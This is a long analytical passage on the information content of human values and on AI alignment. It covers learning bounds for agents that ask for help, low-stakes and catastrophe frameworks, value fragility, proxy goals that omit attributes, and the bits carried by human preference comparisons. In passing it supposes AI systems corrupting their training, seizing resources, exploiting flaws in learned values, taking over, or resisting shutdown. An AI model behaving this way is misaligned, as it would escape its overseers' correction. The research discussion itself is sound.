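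With the test's settings of α = 10^-14, equal prior weights and 17 possible actions, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10^50. The total it limits could not have exceeded 32,768 in any run, and averaged below 487. The limit is so loose that it gives almost no information about how often a practical imitator would ask. The low average is only weak evidence that it would ask rarely, because the test's hypotheses split into 12 features that the imitator could learn independently, and the true demonstrator was among the hypotheses.

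Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and treating the updated weights as the new prior. If hypotheses holding half the remaining weight confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the weight w of the true hypothesis doubles each time, so about 20 demonstrations could raise it from 2^-20 to nearly 1. With w = 1/2 and α = w/100, the limit for two actions falls to about 10^9. But if each wrong hypothesis differs from the true one at only one step, each demonstration removes only one wrong hypothesis, and w rises very slowly.

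The imitator also has a safety guarantee. An event that is extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the world responds in the same way to both. But the proven protection is weak. With the toy test's settings, the formula limits an event's probability to below 1 only if its probability under the demonstrator has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the true demonstrator may not be among the hypotheses, and that they have no general method for estimating w, which is needed to choose α.

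### How many questions a learner has to ask

A learner that sees answers only on request may need far more questions than the number of bits it is missing. For a noisy expert, Sekhari and colleagues give a limit that multiplies log|M| by the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer could still surprise someone who knew all the earlier ones. They also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. In the class with a single "yes" among 2^20 questions, the eluder dimension is about a million. A learner that says "no" without asking will never discover its one mistake, and to be sure of finding the "yes", it must ask nearly every question.

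*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that acts and then asks what an expert would have done in the situations it reached. The learner considers hypotheses about how much future reward each action would bring if the expert took over afterwards. If there are 2^K hypotheses, specifying one takes K bits, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to K. Without stronger assumptions, learning from recorded demonstrations takes an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's behaviour.

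Behaviour can be more complex than the values behind it, because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good options. A learner that matches the expert's results doesn't need to reproduce those choices. However, the guarantee assumes that episodes restart, and its other factors are large. For episodes of ten steps with total rewards between 0 and 1, two actions and an allowed shortfall of 0.1, a 20-bit class needs on the order of 10^10 questions, ignoring constants.

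### Mistakes that nobody can undo

All these limits count mistakes and ignore how much harm each one does. A guarantee of at most 20 mistakes holds equally whether all 20 are bad choices of restaurant or one of them starts a war. Trial and error works only if no single mistake is too harmful, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes this.

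In an example from Hutter's 2000 paper, an agent's first action sends it permanently either to heaven, where it receives the full reward, or to hell, where it receives nothing. Action 0 leads to heaven in one possible environment, and action 1 does in the other. One bit is enough to specify which environment the agent is in, but without that bit the agent can't guarantee a good outcome. Hutter considers counting the wrong choice as a single error, since the agent had no way to know better. That is a fair way to judge the agent's reasoning, but it ignores the permanent loss of reward.

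Judging an agent by how many mistakes it makes can even favour disastrous behaviour. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some environments an agent could keep its count low by entering a trap early, because nothing it does there makes any difference and so no later choice is suboptimal. They call this a failure of the criterion.

An agent that optimises a learned V is especially likely to make serious mistakes, because it searches for outcomes with unusually high scores. Suppose V is accurate on all but 100 of a million possible plans, and wrongly gives those 100 the highest scores. Picking a plan at random would select one of the 100 about once in 10,000 tries, but the optimiser selects one every time. The people who corrected the learner may never have seen a plan like it, because their corrections covered situations that had already come up, and a stronger optimiser can reach more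 situations that had not.

### Low stakes and catastrophes

One reply is to separate learning what people want from avoiding single harmful mistakes. *Low stakes alignment*, by Paul Christiano, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. The period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This definition excludes, for example, situations where an AI could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources. In a low-stakes situation, the system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the losses add up.

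Christiano's goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by at most order ρk√T, where ρ is the most that a single decision can change the total value, k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from one, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, the bound allows a shortfall of about 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. To derive the bound, Christiano replaces the system's decisions with an aligned system's one at a time, so that the total shortfall is a sum of small differences. Standard training methods provably keep such a sum small when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. Neural network losses are not convex, so for them Christiano relies on an informal argument and experiments that broadly agree with it.

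A large K makes the low-stakes condition harder to meet. A learner with a limit of K mistakes and a delay of k decisions could lose about Kkρ in the worst case. If K is 8 × 10^8 and k is 100, that loss is tolerable only if ρ, the fraction of the total that each decision can put at risk, is well under one part in 10^11. A learner that starts with good approximations would lose far less.

Low stakes do not make a system safe if nobody can judge its decisions. Christiano describes a world where safeguards force every large change to happen in thousands of small steps. If people do not understand the steps, the situation can still get worse through changes that each look harmless. One commenter on Christiano's post believes existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. Good performance on decisions people can check is only limited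 evidence for this, because the danger Christiano describes comes from decisions they cannot check.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. The learner fails if it causes a single catastrophe in the real world. During training, but not while it is acting, the learner can ask a judge to look at a record of observations and actions, real or imagined, and say whether it shows a catastrophic decision.

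With unlimited access to the judge, the agent can make its catastrophic mistakes in simulation, where they do no harm. Before each real episode, the designers simulate the agent in every possible environment. Whenever it does something catastrophic, they add the record to its training data with a penalty and start again. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these corrections, so the usual mistake limits still apply. The judge's rule may also be much simpler than V. If a catastrophe is any outcome that V scores below some threshold, the rule takes at most a few more bits to specify than V, and it could take far fewer because it ignores finer distinctions.

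The search is the main obstacle, because just 100 yes-or-no observations can form about 10^30 different sequences. Christiano proposes adversarial training instead, in which a second AI learns to construct situations that make the agent fail. He thinks this method has serious problems and cannot work alone. A human judge would also miss catastrophic actions that look inoffensive, so the judge would have to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

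A commenter questions another assumption, that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. If the environment can be any computable process and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environment produces a catastrophe whatever the agent does. The judge therefore has to decide whether the agent knowingly acted dangerously, which depends on what the agent knew as well as on values.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

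An agent can also ask before it acts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves a guarantee for an agent that can make irreversible mistakes, never restarts and may never see the same situation twice. The agent can consult a mentor, who shows what they would do. It first works out which action it would take by itself, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

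Both the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero over time. The upper limits on both grow only in direct proportion to the complexity of the mentor's policy, measured by the Littlestone dimension or a related quantity, and not exponentially as in trial and error. The exponential dependence is instead on n, the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The limit on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out the other factors, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 530,000 in ten and 930,000 in a hundred. The limit on the extra risk of catastrophe also falls slowly. With ten dimensions, cutting it to a tenth takes about 10^22 times as many steps.

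An agent with this guarantee is only about as good as its mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) proved that, with finitely many situations and hypotheses, an agent can surpass a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

The guarantee also depends on local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation is about as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there would be. Plaut and colleagues report that without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class. In their example, a spot on an X-ray measures 3 mm or 3.1 mm. The two sizes usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity has to treat them as very different.

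For human values, the measure of similarity would have to distinguish a person with real friends from a person in a convincing simulation, even if the two situations were otherwise nearly identical. The agent does not need an explicit formula for similarity, but it must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to people. The measure therefore has to contain some of the information in V before the agent asks its first question.

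## How large human values might be and how exactly they must be specified

Estimates of the size of human values range from about 10^4 to about 10^13 bits. Some are based on the size of a genome or a brain, and others on how much people read when learning to look after a child or an animal. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how much the reader of the description already knows.

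### The genome as an upper limit

Roger Dearnaley's LessWrong post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* begins with an upper limit on that complexity. Given the genomes of humans and of enough crops to feed them, some basic biochemistry, and facts about the Earth's environment, a computer of unlimited power could simulate people down to their atoms, then whole societies. It could study them until it had worked out their values to any desired precision. Dearnaley puts the input at around 10 gigabytes, or 8 × 10^10 bits.

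The human genome accounts for only part of that. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes. Dearnaley thinks even this may be 10 to 100 times too high. Most DNA outside genes probably does very little, and some of the rest is predictable from the fact that it belongs to a viable, intelligent species.

Geneticists estimate how much of the genome matters by looking for positions where natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014) estimates that selection currently does this across 7.1% to 9.2% of the genome, or 4.4 to 5.7 × 10^8 bits. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025) estimates 9.0% to 9.2% for DNA that does not code for proteins, and notes that the first estimates were around 5% or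 6%. The total number of bits varies by less than a factor of two across these estimates.

An older online discussion reached almost the same number by assuming that people maximise their own genes and that the genome compresses to about 70 megabytes, or 5.6 × 10^8 bits. Both assumptions are doubtful. People don't maximise their genes, as their use of contraception shows, and 70 megabytes would require 0.18 bits per base pair, far fewer than lossless compression of a single genome achieves. The functional share of the genome better supports a figure of about half a billion bits.

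Even so, half a billion bits is not a strict upper bound on K(V), because the program also needs the chemistry that turns a genome into a person and a rule for extracting V from the simulated people, which includes a normative assumption. Dearnaley explicitly leaves out whatever history and social context add to human values. On the other hand, much of the functional DNA builds livers and bones and has little to do with values. The larger problem is that the computation may be beyond even a very capable machine. If running time is limited, the genome gives no useful upper bound.

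### Estimates from books

Dearnaley therefore turns to a more practical measure, the amount of information a mildly superhuman AI would need before people could justifiably trust it to cure cancer. The AI would have to understand which tradeoffs people would accept for a cure and how to avoid killing everyone in the process. It would also need this information in a usable form.

The high estimate is the size of a bookcase of textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics, sociology and ecology. A hundred 1,000-page books per subject would total ten million pages. Dearnaley estimates they would take up 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte if they have many illustrations (8 × 10^11 to 8 × 10^12 bits).

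But textbooks consist mostly of facts about the world. A poisoner can learn as much as a doctor from a book on toxicology, so the book doesn't contain what makes the doctor's aims better than the poisoner's. The size of the bookcase measures how much a machine needs to know to act well on V, which could be far more than the length of V.

The low estimate starts from zookeepers, who keep most kinds of animals alive without simulating their cells. Dearnaley expects that an otherwise competent human-level AI could look after one species after reading about ten large books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. Those books come to about 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with illustrations. Life in a zoo is a low standard, but Dearnaley considers it much better than extinction, and people, unlike animals, could tell their keeper what was wrong.

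Dearnaley gets a similar figure from parenting. A handful of good books, about 10 megabytes, can noticeably improve how well people raise children, and Dearnaley guesses that parents learn about ten times that in total, or 100 megabytes. Parenting is also partly instinctive, but Dearnaley thinks the instinctive part is smaller, because people whose own parents were bad often do badly as parents themselves.

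These low figures assume a reader who already understands people. A parenting manual, for example, doesn't explain what pain is, because a parent can already imagine how a child feels. Dearnaley acknowledges this, and lets the machine consult a future language model and the internet without counting either towards the total. The range of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^8 to 8 × 10^12 bits, is therefore an estimate of K(V|y), where y includes a great deal of human writing.

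If y includes a library, though, the books in it shouldn't count toward the description length either. Dearnaley suggests supplying most of the material as a bibliography. A 13-digit book number takes at most 44 bits, so a list of all 10,000 textbooks would take about 440,000 bits, nearly two million times fewer than the books themselves. The machine would also need a way to understand the books and a reason to act on them, which the list doesn't provide.

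Dearnaley's range covers only what a machine needs at the start so that it can safely learn the rest of human values. A complete description in a usable format might be "truly vast". Dearnaley's later post, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, says that even a rough summary of human values probably takes gigabytes, or at least 8 × 10^9 bits.

### What people learn and remember

Language is a useful comparison because it is also a large body of knowledge that people learn from each other. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language by comparing a learner's uncertainty about each part of it before and after learning. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, with a lower estimate of 0.8 million and an upper estimate of 41 million.

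Word meanings make up 96% of the best guess. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a small region in a space of about 300 dimensions. From the distances between related words in a database, they conclude that a meaning takes about one bit per dimension. With 40,000 words and idioms, that makes 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, and grammar adds only about 700. The commentary *How much information is in a language?* finds the paper's assumptions unconvincing. The total does depend almost entirely on the guesses about meaning. But the lower estimate still gives 550,000 bits for meanings, even though it assumes that people are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words.

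The same method can give a rough figure for values. Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake has about 40 terms, which would take 12,000 bits at 300 bits each, or 40,000 at the upper estimate of 1,000 bits each. This is again a conditional complexity, because it assumes the learner already has the 300-dimensional space. The figure is also only as precise as ordinary words. Mollica and Piantadosi note that a meaning may be much narrower than the distance to its nearest neighbour, in which case their method misses some of the information. That could matter for values, which may depend on very fine distinctions.

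Estimates of human memory capacity give another limit. Mollica and Piantadosi cite one of 10^13 bits, based on the number of synapses in the cortex, and one of about 10^9 bits, which Thomas Landauer estimated from people's performance on memory tasks. If Landauer is right, everything one adult has learned, including their learned values, fits in about 125 megabytes. Adding the functional part of the genome gives about 1.5 × 10^9 bits for one person. Other researchers have disputed Landauer's methods, and the sum leaves out the computation needed to grow a brain from a genome.

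| Estimate | Method | Bits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated societies | Genomes of humans and crops, plus background data | 8 × 10^10 | Needs unlimited computation and a rule for getting values out of people |
| Human genome | 3.1 billion base pairs at 2 bits each | 6.2 × 10^9 | Most of it probably does very little |
| Functional genome | The 7.1–9.2% under selection | 4.4–5.7 × 10^8 | Includes the whole body but no culture |
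| Bookcase | 10,000 large textbooks | 8 × 10^11 to 8 × 10^12 | Mostly facts about the world |
| Zookeeping | 20 large books | 8 × 10^8 to 8 × 10^9 | Low standard of care; assumes a capable reader |
| Parenting | Ten times the content of a few good manuals | 8 × 10^8 | Assumes a reader who understands people |
| One person's cortex | Number of synapses | 10^13 | Counts capacity for everything, not just values |
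| One person's memory | Performance on memory tasks | 10^9 | Disputed method; includes all learned facts |
| Frankena's list | 40 terms at 300 to 1,000 bits each | 1.2–4 × 10^4 | Assumes the space of meanings; no finer than ordinary words |

Several estimates fall near 10^9 bits. This is weak evidence that V is about that long, because the genome, a shelf of parenting books and a person's memory contain different things, and none of them is a description of V.

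### How much value one omission can destroy

The size of V matters more if a description that is nearly right can still lose most of the value, as the fragility thesis holds. Arbital gives the example of an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long, and an AI that has only 950 of those bytes. The AI might achieve none of the possible value instead of 95%, for example because the missing 50 bytes said that somebody has to be conscious to experience the good life. Arbital adds that labelled examples may never reveal such a gap. If every example of a good life in the training data involves a conscious person, nothing in the data shows that consciousness is required.

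Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives three examples of what might happen if a mind lacked just one part of human values. A mind that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one ideal experience forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery or love, but not real discoveries or real partners, might fill the future with illusions. A mind that does not value experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoys, although Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible. The essay claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

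Some of the apparent fragility comes from the way a description stores information. The shortest program for V has almost no redundancy, so changing one bit at random could ruin it, even if people would hardly notice small changes in V itself. Similarly, changing one digit of a phone number doesn't give the number of a similar person. It is more useful to compare V with a slightly different value function, however many bits separate their shortest programs.

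Much then depends on how the parts of V combine. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, discusses treating the value of a future as a product of factors. If ten factors each reach 90% of their ideal level, their product is only 35% of the ideal, and if one factor is zero, the product is zero even when the other nine are ideal. If the parts are instead added with equal weight, the total is 90% of the ideal in both cases. Consciousness seems to be a factor, because very little matters in a world without it, while music seems more like one term in a sum.

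### Why most of the bits may be secondary

In reply to the fragility thesis, Dearnaley argues that a large description contains mostly details. A doctor who remembers 99.99% of a medical textbook but believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds is dangerous. But most other errors would do much less harm, and teachers can put the essential facts first. Similarly, an aircraft would crash if certain parts failed, but not if its seats or galley did. Dearnaley thinks it would be a large coincidence if every part of human values were equally vital.

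A rough calculation shows that a learner's chance of getting every essential fact right depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose V contains 100,000 facts of 1,000 bytes each, or 8 × 10^8 bits in total, and a learner gets a random 0.1% of the facts wrong, which is 100 errors. If 100 of the facts are essential, the learner has a 90% chance of getting them all right. With 1,000 essential facts the chance is 37%, and with 10,000 it is less than 1 in 30,000. A designer can improve these odds by checking the essential facts more carefully, but must first identify them.

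Dearnaley also imagines a species of aliens who wiped themselves out. Humans find their libraries and recordings, learn to translate them, and train a language model on their writing. The humans then try to raise a generation of alien children, using remote-controlled puppets as parents. Dearnaley gives less than a 10% chance that they would fail horribly at the first attempt, perhaps through a nutritional error, and thinks it more likely than not that they would soon do better than abusive alien parents. It seems implausible that getting alien values only 99.9% right would doom every child.

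The example is persuasive about care, but the human foster parents have no reason to push the children's lives to an extreme. Dearnaley says that a high proportion of the details are essential in systems that run close to an engineering limit and in systems that face an intelligent opponent. A powerful optimiser pushes every variable as far as it will go, which brings a system close to such a limit. Dearnaley accepts this, but assumes that the AI will be cautious and will not move society far outside familiar conditions until its model of human values is accurate there. Dearnaley and Yudkowsky therefore disagree partly about how the AI will behave, and knowing the complexity of V would not settle that.

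### What happens when a goal leaves things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, mathematically model goals that omit some of what people value. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each attribute. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The machine receives a proxy, a substitute goal that includes only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

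Their example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four amounts equal 5. The proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility has then fallen to about 14.1.

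The final result is worse than the start, but it is still 71% of the best possible. More generally, if no attribute can go below zero in this kind of world, a proxy that includes J of the L attributes ends with √(J/L) of the best possible utility. A proxy that includes 950 of 1,000 attributes would get 97.5%, so leaving out 5% of what people care about loses only 2.5% of the value, the opposite of what happens to Arbital's 950-byte AI.

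The main theorem gives the conditions for a much worse outcome. Choose any level of utility, however low. The machine will eventually push utility down to that level or below, whichever attributes the proxy names and whatever algorithm the machine uses, if two conditions hold:

- The set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level is compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad.
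- At least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough.

The machine can always gain a little more of a named attribute by giving up some of an omitted one. Compactness ensures that past some point the gain is no longer worth the sacrifice, but the machine has no reason to stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns make the set compact, given some further assumptions. Diminishing returns here means that the benefit of spending another unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The further assumptions are that total benefit and total resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that every unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

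How far the omitted attributes can fall matters a lot, as an example with 1,000 attributes shows. Suppose an amount x of any attribute is worth 1 − 2^-x, and the amounts can total at most 5,000. Each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before, and negative amounts quickly become terrible. The best plan gives every attribute 5 units, for a total value of about 969.

| Error in the proxy | Lowest possible amount of an attribute | Total value |
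|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or below | 969 |
| Gives half the attributes twice the correct weight | 0 or below | 967 |
| Omits 50 attributes | 0 | 925 |
| Omits 50 attributes | −4 | 179 |
| Omits 50 attributes | −10 | −50,200 |

Leaving out the same 50 attributes, and so the same number of bits, can lose 5% of the value or produce a catastrophe, depending on how bad the worst case is for each attribute. For an attribute such as variety in music, the worst case may be that there is none, but for freedom from pain it may be far worse than nothing.

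With a different V, the omission might do no harm. If every unit of every attribute is worth the same and takes the same resources to produce, the machine can move resources between attributes without changing total value. Such a V violates the compactness condition, because one attribute can fall forever while another rises to compensate. People presumably do not accept such trades without limit, since no amount of wealth makes up for having no air to breathe.

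### Errors that are mild and errors that are not

Giving half the attributes twice the correct weight reduces the value by only 0.2% in this example, because the machine still spends something on every attribute. This supports an argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, which points out that the usual illustrations of fragility involve somebody writing a list and forgetting an item. Somebody who described a face from memory might forget the nostrils, but a system that learned from pictures would rarely produce a face without them. A machine that learned values from many examples might likewise get them all slightly wrong without leaving any out.

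A commenter on the essay replies that a maximiser would look for bugs in a learned model of morality. Image classifiers have such bugs, since people can construct pictures that fool them but would not fool a human. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes a more recent comment in which Yudkowsky makes a related point. Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to differ from ours by much more than one missing value such as music. He thinks it more likely that a machine will learn some terms of V roughly correctly on its training data, but that what maximises those terms outside the data will be nothing like what the designers intended.

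*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small error in how goals are weighted can also be severe. An instrumental goal, such as money, is useful mainly as a means to a terminal goal, which is what people want in itself. In the paper's main example, an agent can stay at the instrumental goal or move on to the terminal one. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state.

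Suppose the terminal goal earns 100 and the agent can reach it about once every 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy wrongly gives 5 for each step at the instrumental goal, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying there forever, averaging 5 per step and achieving nothing that people want. The error is only a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal, but the agent can collect it at every step. In the example with 1,000 attributes, diminishing returns prevented any one attribute from dominating the total. A learned V could contain this error if the people who train it approve of progress towards a goal as well as of reaching it.

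The risk also depends on how hard the machine optimises. In the earlier example, a learned V wrongly scored 100 bad plans highest out of a million, so a maximiser would always pick one of them. A quantilizer, a proposed design that picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent of plans, would pick a bad one 1% of the time if it chose from the top 10,000. This is much safer, but it gives up some of the benefit of finding the best plan, and a 1% risk is still too high if the bad plans are catastrophic.

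### How much has to be right at the start

People may also be able to correct a machine's goal before it does much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a machine that leaves every attribute outside its proxy unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain in utility, provided that the proxy values the attributes it includes as people do. But the machine would have to know what to hold constant, and the list of everything people care about is a large part of what the proxy was missing.

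Their other remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people name the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. Near the current state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in utility, so people can issue a new proxy before the machine moves too far. This is guaranteed to work only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy, and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without getting something for it. If the machine might waste resources, people can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately.

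Under further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, people name only the two attributes that give the most and the least utility for the resources they use, and the machine holds everything else constant. Picking two attributes out of 1,000 takes about 19 bits. People never have to write down all of V in advance, but they must judge correctly at each step how much they care about small changes to the two attributes.

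*But exactly how complex and fragile?* considers whether people can correct a machine faster than it pushes the world in the wrong direction more important than the distance between its values and V. If an AI takes over the world suddenly, its errors may last forever. If its influence grows gradually, the outcome depends on which process is faster. Corporations and political processes are already imperfectly aligned with human values, and laws and social pressure keep them partly under control. Comparing AI systems to them is reasonable as long as people can understand and reverse what the systems do, but there is little reason to expect laws and social pressure to control a system that can outmanoeuvre them.

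In a later post, Dearnaley suggests that the machine could do much of the correcting itself. It would need to understand that fallible humans built it, that its goals may therefore be wrong, that its makers want those goals to match their own, and that it should put what they want ahead of what it wants. Dearnaley states these points in 231 words, or about 1.5 kilobytes (12,000 bits). A machine that accepted them would treat any remaining error in its values as a defect and try to fix it.

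The 12,000 bits are English text, so this is another conditional complexity. The post offers GPT-4's sensible answers to questions about misaligned AI as a sign that the model already had the necessary information. Those answers are good evidence that it understood the argument, but much weaker evidence that it would act on the argument when doing so conflicted with another goal. The machine's goals must also include being corrected, and an error in this goal is especially serious because it can prevent people from repairing the others.

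Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation of long-term goals that are not exactly right would produce a world of almost no value to humans, but notes that the usual theoretical arguments for this also apply to small differences between people. Carlsmith thinks the demand for exactly right values applies to an AI that nobody will be able to correct. To follow instructions safely, an AI need only reject actions such as resisting shutdown in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Its reasons can be quite unlike a person's, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though some strange pictures fool it. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this in machines that are smarter than humans and have motives people don't understand.

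## How much information human feedback carries

People can correct a machine's goal only as fast as they can give it information about V. AI companies mostly do this by showing someone two outputs of a model and asking which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that learns to score outputs as people would, and then use its scores to train the main model. Each comparison carries at most one bit, and measurements of how often people disagree suggest that it actually carries between 0.16 and 0.37 bits.

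### The bits in one comparison

The information in an answer is the amount by which it reduces the learner's uncertainty. If the learner thinks either output is equally likely to be the better one, and the person never makes a mistake, the answer carries exactly one bit. If the person picks the wrong output with probability p, the answer carries 1 − h(p) bits, where

h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

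is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains because the answer may be wrong. Even occasional mistakes are expensive. At p = 0.1 the answer carries only 0.53 bits, and at p = 0.5 it carries none, because the person might as well toss a coin.

Nobody can measure p directly, since that would require a list of the right answers, so researchers measure how often people agree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared pairs of summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 72.6% agreement.

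Both labellers make mistakes, so suppose they err independently at the same rate p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)² + p². This equals 73% when p is about 0.16, and each answer then carries 0.37 bits. If we instead treat one labeller's answers as the truth, the other is wrong 27% of the time, so p = 0.27 and each answer carries only 0.16 bits.

Majority votes give a rough check on how often the researchers erred. Where several people had labelled the same summaries, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers erred independently, agreement should have reached 81% if the researchers were always right, or 78% if they erred as often as the labellers. The observed 77% is closer to the second figure, but this is weak evidence, because a majority vote would also help little if the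 labellers tended to get the same hard questions wrong.

Shared mistakes are a problem for both calculations. If all labellers tend to prefer the longer answer, they agree more often, and the formula counts their agreement as information about V when it is information about the judging process J. Two people may also disagree because they want different things, and the formula counts their disagreement as noise.

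### Why some questions carry less

An answer the learner could have predicted carries little information. If the learner assigns probability a to a particular answer, the answer carries h(a) − h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function and p is the probability that the person errs. If the learner is 95% sure which output is better, an answer from someone who never errs carries 0.29 bits, and one from someone who errs 16% of the time carries 0.08 bits.

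The questions people answer reliably often have predictable answers. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a weaker model's summary and one written by a person. If their errors were independent, each answer carried 0.23 bits on the hardest comparisons and 0.49 on the easiest, but only for a learner with no information about which summary is better. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, shows the same problem. When labellers called one response significantly better, Meta's safety reward model predicted their choice 94% of the time, so their answer could give that model at most about 0.32 bits. When they called the difference negligible or were unsure, the model was right only 55% of the time, but those labels were much noisier. The most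 useful questions are those that people can answer reliably but the learner cannot yet predict.

Repeating a question also yields less information than asking a new one. With p = 0.16, three answers to unrelated questions carry 1.1 bits, while three answers to the same question carry 0.71. The comparisons in a ranking overlap in a similar way. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C adds no information. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so ranking them carries at most 18.5 bits. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. Handling each prompt's pairs together solved this.

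A comparison can also leave out an option needed to reveal a person's preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a grieving person who might want a reply that draws on their faith, or a secular one. If every reply is secular, the person's choice carries no information about which kind they prefer, however carefully they answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

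They then tried to train models towards particular values, using an AI judge in place of a person who held them. With ordinary sets of replies, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. With the diverse sets, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the replies it chose between. Offering better options therefore seems to matter more than collecting more answers.

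### How much feedback companies have collected

InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. These rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses each one covered, but they carry at most 19 to 76 kilobytes of information, even if no labeller made a mistake. A year later, *Llama 2* reported that Meta had collected 1,418,091 comparisons, which carry 28 to 65 kilobytes at 0.16 to 0.37 bits each. Meta added public datasets to reach 2.9 million comparisons, about a million of which came from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

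Recent collections are much larger, mostly because machines do the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and trained their reward models on the best 26 million. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of them. The real number may be much lower, because the team's fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Language models and reward models judged the rest, guided by human-labelled examples.

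A machine-made label cannot contain more information about people than the machine already got from human labels and writing. Machine labels can still correct bad data or pass knowledge from a large model to a small one. But adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the Skywork reward models. The relevant figure for counting human feedback is the 500,000.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used far more human input, in the form of about 15 million pairs built from StackExchange votes. A program paired answers to the same question that had different vote scores. At the usual rate, the pairs carry 0.3 to 0.7 megabytes of information, but they overlap, and most of the votes concern technical answers. In a smaller trial with 800,000 pairs, votes from the mathematics site alone predicted chatbot users' preferences as well as votes from all the sites did (62.9% against 62.8%).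 Much of the information the votes carry about general preferences therefore seems to repeat across topics.

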